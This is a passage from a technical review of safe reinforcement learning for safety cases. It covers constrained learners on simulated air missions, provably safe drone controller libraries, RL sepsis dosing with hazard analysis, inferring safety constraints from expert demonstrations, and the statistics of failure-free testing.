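| PPO | Nothing | 44.2% | 42.9% | 100% | 0% |
| PPO-Lag | Expected cost | 0.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 27% |
| PPO-Lag+M | Expected cost, with known closed routes removed | 6.8% | 7.9% | 76.5% | 20% |
| CPO | Expected cost | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.0% | 55% |
| FOCOPS | Expected cost | 0.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 47% |
| ASCPO | Upper bound on cost | 0.8% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 95% |
| HardNet-PPO | Risk of each plan | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 26% |

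PPO is a widely used RL algorithm, and PPO-Lag adds the Lagrangian to it. CPO and FOCOPS handle the limit on expected cost in other ways. Unconstrained PPO committed 1,325 violations with its most probable plans. Of these, 1,000 were entries into closed airspace, which its reward did not penalise, and 325 were losses of crewed aircraft, which it did. With the penalty alone, the loss rate was still about 11%, twice the limit for all violations combined.

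The learners that limit expected cost did far better, but two of their policies show how an average can hide frequent violations in one scenario. One CPO policy violated a limit in 34 of 200 missions in one scenario and in none of the other 800. Its overall rate of 3.4% was within the permitted rate, but crews on that kind of mission faced a rate of 17%. A PPO-Lag+M policy had 39 violations, all in one scenario. An average over an operating domain that mixes easy and hard conditions can hide the same problem, so a safety case should state the rate for each kind of condition.

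Bagci and colleagues propose HardNet-PPO, which limits the risk of each individual plan. Five classifiers, trained on the missions flown so far, predict each plan's chance of a violation. Except during limited exploration, the policy can choose a plan only if the highest of the five predictions is within a threshold, initially 5%. The last layer of the network gives every other plan a probability of zero. Towards the end of training, the algorithm checks the predictions against further missions and tightens the threshold where necessary. HardNet-PPO was the only learner whose measured violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario and training run, in both kinds of test.

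HardNet-PPO's lead is narrower than that result suggests. When the learners used their most probable plans, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS had slightly fewer violations (12 each) than HardNet-PPO (16), and PPO-Lag also earned about the same reward. HardNet-PPO was clearly better with sampled plans and during training, when it violated limits in 4% of its missions. Half of the 12 runs that limited expected cost were still over the limit when training ended, so more training might have improved them. ASCPO hardly learned, possibly because it was designed for tasks with many steps. The study had only three training runs per learner. Each mission involved one decision, so the study could not test how errors build up in a controller that acts many times a second.

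### Controllers that are safe by construction

HardNet-PPO guarantees that the policy will choose an approved plan, but the approval depends on learned predictions that may be wrong. Developers get a stronger guarantee if they can prove that every available choice is safe. In a simple case, restricting the output is enough. If both wheel speeds of the delivery vehicle were limited to values between 0 and 1, the vehicle could not travel in reverse, whatever its reward. It also could not back out of a dead end or turn on the spot, which requires the wheels to turn in opposite directions.

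*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated four-rotor drone that must fly to a point and hover there. Every tenth of a second, the learned policy selects one of 81 conventional controllers rather than commanding the rotors itself. The controllers differ in their gains, the numbers that set how strongly they correct each error. Some are better for fast approaches and others for steady hovering.

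It would not be enough to show that each controller is stable by itself, because switching between two stable controllers at the wrong moments can make a system unstable. Tsai and colleagues therefore look for one measure of error that works for all 81. They collect the errors in position, velocity and other quantities in a vector $z$ of 14 numbers and define

$$V(z)=z^{\top}Pz,\qquad A_i^{\top}P+PA_i\preceq -Q\quad\text{for every controller } i .$$

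The matrix $A_i$ describes how the errors develop under controller $i$, and all the controllers share the positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q$. $V$ is zero when the drone follows its planned path exactly and grows with the errors. The condition on the right means that every controller acts to reduce $V$. Changes in the planned path can increase $V$, but only by a limited amount. If the designers choose a large enough level $\rho$, the controllers' effect is at least as strong as that of the path changes whenever $V$ reaches $\rho$. If the drone starts with $V\le\rho$, $V$ then stays at or below $\rho$, regardless of the order in which the policy switches controllers. The designers also choose $\rho$ small enough that all the errors remain within their required bounds.

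The proof covers every policy that selects from the 81 controllers, including one that selects at random. The agent can therefore explore from the start of training without leaving the safe set, and the reward needs no safety penalty. The proof also holds after retraining, which would help a developer who has to argue that each new version of a policy is safe.

But the proof is about a model of the drone, and it assumes that the model is exact, that the rotors never reach their limits and that there is no delay. "Safe" means only that the drone stays close to its planned path, so the theorem doesn't rule out a path that runs into a wall. Tsai and colleagues ran 700 simulations from starting points throughout the safe set, and the drone never left it. In the main test, all the policies were safe under normal conditions, and the average hovering error was 10.9 millimetres with the learned policy,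 down from 13.3 with a fixed controller from the same library.

Further tests covered conditions outside the proof. With sensor readings delayed by 60 milliseconds, the policy remained safe in every run, while a policy that selected from a library without a common proof was safe in only 2% of runs. At 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe. The difference at 60 milliseconds is weaker evidence for the proof than it seems, because the second library also had a wider range of gains, including more aggressive ones, and aggressive controllers generally tolerate delay badly. RL improved performance here but not safety, since the fixed controller was as safe as the learned policy in all the reported conditions.

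Restricting the form of a controller can also reduce performance. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) compares three flight controllers for a simulated interceptor missile: a standard autopilot, an autopilot whose gains are adjusted by a learned policy, and a fully learned controller. Under ideal conditions they performed equally well. With a manoeuvring target, slight sensor distortion and uncertain aerodynamics, the standard autopilot came within 25 centimetres of the target in 70% of runs, the version with learned gains in 80%, and the fully learned controller in 95%. Gaudet suggests that developers could certify the version with learned gains much as they certify current autopilots, by limiting the gains to a range with an adequate stability margin. He did not carry out that certification, and he points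 out that the usual stability checks are only approximate for such aircraft even without learning.

Many controllers have no library of proven behaviours to choose from. In those cases, a designer can let the policy command the machine directly and add a filter that corrects unsafe commands while the system runs, but this also depends on a model of the system.

### Learning where danger lies

A limit on the finished policy does not prevent harm during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) defines safe exploration as limiting the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from the learning process. The paper includes the testing of automated cars on public roads, since companies use it to collect training data. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's managers could check recordings of how attentive the test drivers were, but rarely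 did. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The case shows that limits on exploration depend on people as well as algorithms, although the car was not trying out random actions as an RL agent does.

An obvious objection to strict limits is that an agent kept from all mistakes may never learn where the danger lies. Bragg and Habli raised it with their example of the child and the hot surface, and the air-mission study provides measurements. A learner has to try a plan many times to establish that it is safe. If a plan's true violation rate were 5%, the chance of 59 missions in a row without a violation would be

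$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048 .$$

It takes at least 59 missions without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is no higher than 5%. HardNet-PPO could explore outside its approved plans in a scenario only while violations stayed below 5% of the missions there, so one violation stopped exploration for about 20 missions. In one difficult scenario, two of its three training runs attempted the attack only 58 and 64 times in 1,200 missions. Nearly all of those attempts ended in violations, and both runs settled on standing down. The third run found a safe and effective plan under the same rules, apparently through luck in its early choices.

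Bagci and colleagues want violation rates reported together with how often the system declines to act and what it achieves when it does act, because a learner that never acts commits no violations. The same problem arises with a delivery vehicle that never collides because it rarely leaves its parking space.

The usual reply to the objection is that the agent can make its mistakes in simulation, which is reasonable if the simulator is accurate. Nobody was at risk in the simulated air missions, so there was no safety reason to restrict exploration. Unconstrained PPO found safe and effective plans in three of its six runs in the two hardest scenarios, after a period in which about two thirds of its missions violated a limit. In the other three runs, it settled on plans that violated a limit almost every time. Unrestricted exploration is therefore not enough on its own, but developers could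 use such runs to find promising plans and then test each one before allowing its use.

However, the agent learns where danger begins in the simulator, and that boundary may be different in reality. In the drone study, 40 milliseconds of extra delay separated complete safety from complete failure. A developer who underestimated the delay by that much would train the agent on the wrong boundary. Simulators also tend to be least reliable for skidding, collisions and other extreme events, because developers have little data about them. The case for learning about danger in a simulator is weakest in medicine, where simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones.

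### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The best doses are uncertain, so researchers have used RL to learn dosing policies from hospital records. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) examines what could go wrong if a hospital used one such policy.

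The policy takes 48 features of a patient as input and recommends one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. In the version that Jia and colleagues trained, the policy earns 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 otherwise, with smaller rewards along the way based on organ function and blood lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply. The doctor records their own recommendation before seeing the policy's and making a decision, which lets researchers measure how much the policy influences the doctor.

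Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the delivery of vasopressors, asking at each step what would happen if something was omitted or done unnecessarily, late or incorrectly. They identified six hazards, including a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation too readily. Five concerned the design of the RL system, and the team derived safety requirements from these. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice.

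Jia and colleagues counted the patients for whom the dose jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step. Among 2,160 test patients, the clinicians made such a jump for 3%, while the learned policy recommended one for 35%. The policy's reward did not depend on the change between doses, so it could recommend whatever dose had the highest predicted return at each step.

They made two changes. They added the latest change in dose to the features that the policy observes, and they added a penalty to the function that training minimises:

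$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q_{\text{target}}-Q)^2\bigr]+w_1\max\bigl(|Q|-Q_{\text{thresh}},0\bigr)+w_2\max\bigl(|\Delta v|-0.75,\,0\bigr).$$

$Q$ is the network's prediction of the return. The first term measures its prediction error, and the second discourages implausibly large predictions. The new third term is zero until the change in dose, $\Delta v$, exceeds 0.75, and then grows with the size of the jump. After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden jump fell from 35% to 8%.

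This convincingly shows what hazard analysis can add. The usual performance measures had not revealed the problem, and a clinician and safety engineers turned a vague concern into a number that the developers could use in training. The resulting policy still recommended sudden jumps for almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but it specifies only "close", without a figure. A weighted penalty like this one reduces a behaviour without setting a limit on it. A complete ban might also be wrong, since some of the clinicians' jumps may have been necessary.

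The 0.75 threshold also misses some large jumps. The five vasopressor levels have typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from the lowest level to the highest exceeds the threshold, but a jump from the second lowest to the highest is 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted. A policy could therefore reduce its measured rate by starting patients on a tiny dose before a large increase. Jia and colleagues do not break down the smaller changes, so it is unclear whether this happened. They could check by counting all jumps to the highest level.

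Their safety case develops the argument for only this hazard. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, extended the approach to four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, another RL system for sepsis.

More recent work often states the limits as separate costs, as in a CMDP. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a violation when blood lactate exceeds 4.0 millimoles per litre, when oxygen saturation falls below 88%, or when the vasopressor dose is too high. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its lactate limit at 8.5, so a policy could satisfy this limit and badly violate the benchmark's. Constrained learning works equally well mathematically with either number, so clinicians have to justify the choice. The benchmark also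 does not count the sudden changes in dose that Jia and colleagues found, which suggests that developers still need a hazard analysis to decide what to count. Developers can also infer the limits from what experts avoid doing.

Learning from records again leaves the agent with no examples of mistakes. Clinicians rarely make extreme changes in dose, so the data contain little about their effects, and a network's predictions for such changes are largely guesses. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies conservative Q-learning to steroid doses. This method lowers the predicted return of actions that are rare in the data, which keeps the policy closer to what clinicians did. The policy is therefore less likely to choose untested treatments, including any that would have been better.

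Relying on records also limits how well researchers can test the learned policy. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) cannot test its policy on live patients, so it partly evaluates how often the policy agrees with clinicians. Agreement is reassuring, but a policy that always agreed with clinicians would not improve on their decisions.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these recent studies, applied RL to the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. According to Lesnick's summary for clinicians, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment happened to match the recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds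 ratio 0.81).

Those patients may have differed in other ways, such as having more attentive doctors. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, explains how to judge this with the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the whole result. For an odds ratio of 0.81 and a common outcome such as death from septic shock, the E-value is about 1.46. A factor that made both the matching treatment and survival about 1.5 times as likely could therefore produce the entire effect. That is not very strong by intensive care standards, so the result justifies a trial more than a change in practice.

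A related trial of 2,050 patients compares a lower and a higher norepinephrine dose as the threshold for adding vasopressin, according to *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, BiotechHunter's copy of the registration. Because both thresholds are fixed, the trial can show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, but not whether a learned policy chooses the moment well. If a fixed threshold brings most of the benefit, hospitals may prefer it because a doctor can check a single number at the bedside.

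## Inferring safety constraints from expert behaviour

People follow many safety rules that they never write down. The clinicians in the sepsis records, for example, mostly avoided sudden changes in dose. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever its task. The owner can easily forget to specify this, because a human helper would already know it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about driving. A person who wants to arrive quickly still obeys traffic rules, but rewarding a policy only for quick journeys does not train it to obey them.

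Inverse constrained RL tries to infer safety constraints from expert behaviour. Developers supply the reward, expert demonstrations and usually a simulator, and the algorithm searches for a constraint that explains why the expert gave up reward. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges. The lower one is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it, which the simulator omits, so the expert takes the upper bridge. Because the algorithm is given the reward, it can detect that the expert's route is needlessly long and infer that the lower bridge is off limits, but it cannot infer the reason.

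### Alternating between policy and constraint

A constrained Markov decision process takes the cost as given and asks for a policy. The inverse problem starts from the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and asks for the cost. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of a quantity $f$ over a run, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of cost functions that the developers are willing to consider. Kim and colleagues look for the policy that solves

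$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\bigl[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\bigr]\le 0 .$$

The policy must earn as much reward $r$ as possible while incurring no more cost than the expert under any cost function in the family $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true cost function, such a policy is at least as safe as the expert, even though nobody knows which function is the true one.

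The algorithm approaches this solution in rounds:

1. Start with some cost function, for example one that is zero everywhere.
2. Train a policy for maximum reward, keeping its expected cost no higher than the expert's under the current cost function.
3. Run the policy and find the states that it visits and the expert avoids.
4. Choose the cost function that gives the policies trained so far the largest excess cost over the expert, with an extra term that keeps it from swinging between rounds.
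5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the cost function that performs best on validation data.

In the first round, a delivery vehicle takes the shortest route. If the expert never takes that route, the next cost function assigns it a high cost, and the vehicle tries its second choice. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the cost functions yields a policy that achieves at least the expert's reward and exceeds the expert's true cost by a margin that shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true cost, does not account for errors from having few demonstrations, and applies only to the task the expert demonstrated.

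### Two constraints that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a warehouse floor is a grid of three rows and four columns. The vehicle starts at the left end of the middle row and must reach the right end. Two cells, X and Y, lie between them. Each move to a neighbouring cell carries a one-point penalty, and the vehicle cannot move diagonally. The direct route through X and Y takes three moves. The expert instead goes up, along the whole top row and down again, which takes five.

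A spill on X would explain this, and so would a spill on Y. To compare such explanations, Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They assume that the expert follows a permitted route $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward, $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. Forbidding something shrinks $Z(C)$ and makes every remaining route more probable. In the grid, it is simplest to assume that the expert always takes a shortest permitted route and chooses at random among equals.

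| Forbidden cells | Shortest permitted routes | Probability of one trip along the top | Probability of five such trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| Y | 4 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| X and Y | 2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| X, Y and the bottom row | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two constraints fit equally well, and further trips along the top cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters as soon as somebody orders a delivery to Y.

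The last row of the table is more worrying. The more a constraint forbids, the better it fits, so the best fit forbids every cell that the expert did not visit. But the bottom row of the grid may be safe. A driver who always turns left out of habit produces the same five trips, and because the model does not account for habits, those trips count as strong evidence of danger below. Scobee and Sastry avoid this trivial solution by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time. They always add the one that rules out the most expected behaviour, and they stop when another would hardly improve the fit. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden items with a neural network and penalise it for forbidding too much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this trade-off between fit and size as a setting that developers choose. How much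 a learned constraint forbids therefore depends on that setting as well as on the expert.

### Using several tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks provide better evidence than a penalty on size. An expert who delivers a parcel to Y by way of the top row shows that Y is permitted and that X is the problem. A delivery to the bottom right corner would clear the bottom row. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) proposed looking for one constraint that holds across tasks, such as avoiding the scene of an accident wherever a car is going. Kim and colleagues build this into the alternating procedure. Suppose there are $K$ tasks, each with its own reward, expert and policy $\pi_i$. Let $G_i$ be the extra reward that the policy earns over the expert on task $i$, and $D_i(c)$ the extra cost that it incurs under the cost function $c$. With a separate price $\lambda_i$ per unit of cost for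 each task, they solve

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(\lambda_i D_i(c)-G_i\bigr).$$

All the tasks share the cost function $c$, so forbidding a cell that an expert used in any task also penalises that expert.

An experiment tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A network trained on demonstrations of one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and averaging them also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

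Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues show that it takes as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and that the constraint must limit each expert. The 12-cell warehouse, with four moves per cell, would need 48 policies. They call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems and offer a weaker guarantee that, given enough randomly drawn tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint will be about as safe as the experts on average over new tasks. This is reasonable for building a good controller, but an average over routes is not enough for a safety case about one particular delivery route.

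### Tests with simple and complex systems

Scobee and Sastry first tested their algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and an agent would rarely have made that move even without the ban. They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and used a reward for short paths that they had learned from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty space. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three free ones.

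More recent work uses inferred constraints to build other safety components. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes a way to train a control barrier function, which defines a set of states that the system can always remain in and lets a filter correct commands that would leave it. Training such a function normally requires examples labelled safe and unsafe. Yang and Sibai infer a constraint from demonstrations and use it to label new simulated runs, which then serve as the training data. They compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

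| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Collisions, ROCBF | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 69.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Four-rotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

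"Collision" here includes the pendulum leaving its permitted range. Yang and Sibai describe their results as comparable to those with true labels. That is fair for the first three systems but not for the drone, which collided 11 times as often as it did with true labels. A shortcut in training explains some of the difference, but without it the drone's collision rate was 9.3%, still six times as high as with true labels.

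The results also depend heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for two of the systems, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and suggest trying several values on validation data. That works in a simulator with known obstacles, but it is harder when nobody has written the rule down, because the developers then have no violations to count.

### Demonstrations by people

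Experts in these studies are often programs that follow the true constraint, which makes them more consistent than people. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), however, Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 violation-free demonstrations per task from a person at a keyboard. Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't produce an explicit constraint. It continues the approach of *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), where they trained a policy to imitate safe behaviour directly.

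In SafeQIL, a network estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ resembles the demonstrated ones. As $\phi(s)$ falls, the algorithm gives less weight to the task reward and more to a penalty of $\log\phi(s)$, which is about −0.7 when $\phi(s)$ is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. The algorithm also discourages estimates of future reward that are higher for an unfamiliar state than for a matching demonstrated one. Training therefore encourages the policy to return to familiar states after leaving them.

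Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL on four simulated tasks with three other methods: Anwar and colleagues' method (ICRL); VICRL, a later version that estimates a probability distribution over constraints; and an ordinary RL algorithm that ignores safety. The table gives the mean safety cost per run over three training runs, with the mean reward in brackets. For ICRL, it gives the results for whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

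| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | ICRL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.1 (8.2) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons with a car | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box with a car | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 178.8 (1.2) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

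Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently lowers violation costs compared with ICRL and VICRL. Their results support this for ICRL, but VICRL had a lower mean cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. The stronger evidence for SafeQIL is that it lost less reward on the two car tasks, although its reward there was still negative. Its cost on the button task also varied widely, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

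The comparison with the human is more important for assurance, because SafeQIL still violated constraints after learning from a person who never did. The person also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, most methods generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted over days of recording, so that the data paired similar situations with conflicting actions. Scobee and Sastry had found that more demonstrations led to fewer false constraints, but their demonstrations came from a simulated expert that behaved exactly as the model assumes.

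### Learning without unsafe data

The alternating procedure has to let policies break the true constraint to discover it. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. ICSDICE, an earlier method, avoids new trials by learning from a fixed log, but the log has to include behaviour that may be unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers the constraint from safe demonstrations alone.

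They first learn a model of how the system moves. They then take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter the expert's actions slightly and use the model to predict what would have happened. Suppose the altered actions $a_h$ lead through states $s_h$ over $H$ steps, and let $V(s_H)$ be the most reward that anyone could still earn from the last state without breaking the constraint. If

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^{H}V(s_H)$$

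is greater than the same sum for the expert's own actions, the altered stretch must violate the constraint somewhere. Otherwise an optimal expert would have taken it. The algorithm uses these imagined violations as its unsafe examples. It also uses the fact that, where a constraint stops an optimal expert, the pull of the reward and the resistance of the constraint must balance, which gives information about the boundary from the demonstrations themselves.

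In four simulated mazes, a planner that used the learned constraint spent 4% to 9% of its time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true constraint, the planner spent up to 6% there because it cut corners. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 steps per 1,000 to 2.8. The constraint learner was trained on only 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 from other policies. However, Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' policies on logged transitions after removing those that the constraint marked as unsafe. This filtering is useful mainly when the log contains unsafe behaviour.

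The argument depends on the expert being optimal. If a cautious driver leaves a metre more clearance than necessary, a closer path earns more reward, and the algorithm will mark it as a violation even though it is safe. The method also needs a known reward and an accurate model of motion near the demonstrations.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why the direction of an error matters. A simulated robot was allowed only at positions of −3 or above. Zhang and colleagues' method estimated this limit at −2.05, and ICSDICE estimated it at −3.99. The errors are almost equal in size, but the first estimate rules out some safe positions, while the second permits some forbidden ones.

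### What a safety case can do with a learned constraint

In a safety case, a learned constraint is an inferred safety requirement. Engineers can normally explain how a requirement controls a hazard, but only the expert's behaviour links a learned constraint to the hazard. The team therefore has to show both that the policy satisfies the constraint and that the constraint covers the hazard. Showing the second requires evidence from outside the demonstrations.

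Constraints inferred from expert behaviour also permit the experts' mistakes. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm cannot forbid anything that appears in even one demonstration. The clinicians in the sepsis records occasionally changed a dose suddenly, so a strict method of this kind would permit sudden changes for every patient. Kim and colleagues' method would instead limit the policy to making them about as often as the clinicians did. That is closer to Jia and colleagues' requirement, but it copies the clinicians' unjustified changes along with the necessary ones. If every driver in a warehouse takes a blind corner too fast, neither method will infer a constraint that prevents it.

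Situations missing from the demonstrations cause methods to forbid too much or too little. A method that treats unfamiliar states as dangerous will forbid safe ones, which mostly reduces performance. One that favours small constraints will permit dangerous states that the expert had no reason to enter, as with the diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid. That omission was harmless while the goal lay to the right. If developers later reuse the constraint for a goal up and to the left, the agent will have reason to make the forbidden move, and the constraint will not prevent it.

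A wrong reward can produce the same errors. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known. If the warehouse driver uses the top row because its floor is smoother, but the written reward includes only distance, the algorithm will wrongly infer a hazard in the middle.

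The constraint also depends on the machine that produced the data. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not only the states in which it has happened. This is useful for prevention, but it ties the constraint to the system's dynamics. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs two metres, so a constraint learned on dry floors would let it get too close to obstacles. Anwar and colleagues report that their constraints transferred to agents with different bodies, but the braking example suggests that a team should check the transfer again for each new vehicle, load and floor.

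The team can limit $\mathcal{F}$ to constraints that people can read, such as a minimum distance that increases with speed. When Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of speed or position, they recovered the true limit in simulation, and a reviewer could have compared it with the vehicle's braking distance. The team can also compare the constraint with known hazards and test it on demonstrations by other experts doing other tasks. States that the constraint permits but no expert has visited deserve the most attention, since an error there can cause harm.

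A learned constraint may be most useful before the safety case is complete, as a source of questions for the hazard analysis. An engineer can show a driver or clinician the states the algorithm marked and ask why they avoid those states. If the answer is a spill or a dangerous drop in blood pressure, the team can write an ordinary requirement and record the reason. If the answer is habit, the team can remove the constraint.

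## Testing and formally verifying a trained controller

A team that has written safety requirements must still show that the trained policy meets them. It can run the policy many times and count the failures, or formally verify it by proving mathematically that a certain kind of failure cannot happen. A proof covers every situation in a stated range, including those that never come up in tests, but it applies to a mathematical model of the system.

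### What failure-free trials show

Suppose a frozen controller fails on each mission with an unknown probability $p$, and that the outcome of one mission does not affect the next. The chance of $n$ missions in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, the team can rule that value out, because a controller that bad would probably have failed by then. The largest value that the team cannot rule out satisfies

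$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For the delivery vehicle's limit of one collision in ten missions, 29 missions without a collision are enough. A limit of one failure in a thousand missions requires 2,995 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, the team needs about 4,740 missions in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

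Aviation engineers commonly limit failures that could destroy an airliner to one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need 342 years. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could finish in about four months, but the result would depend on how accurate the simulators were. Every retraining would also restart the count, because test results apply only to the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

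*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the controller meets its target. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before testing. With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

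Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the developers have met an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and the method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After $n$ missions without a failure, the confidence that $p$ is no higher than a weaker bound $b$ is at least

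$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

An assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 needs 1,731 failure-free missions to become 95% confident that it is below one in 1,000. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the team has to justify it with other evidence, and a new learned controller has no service history.

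### Trials that do not represent real use

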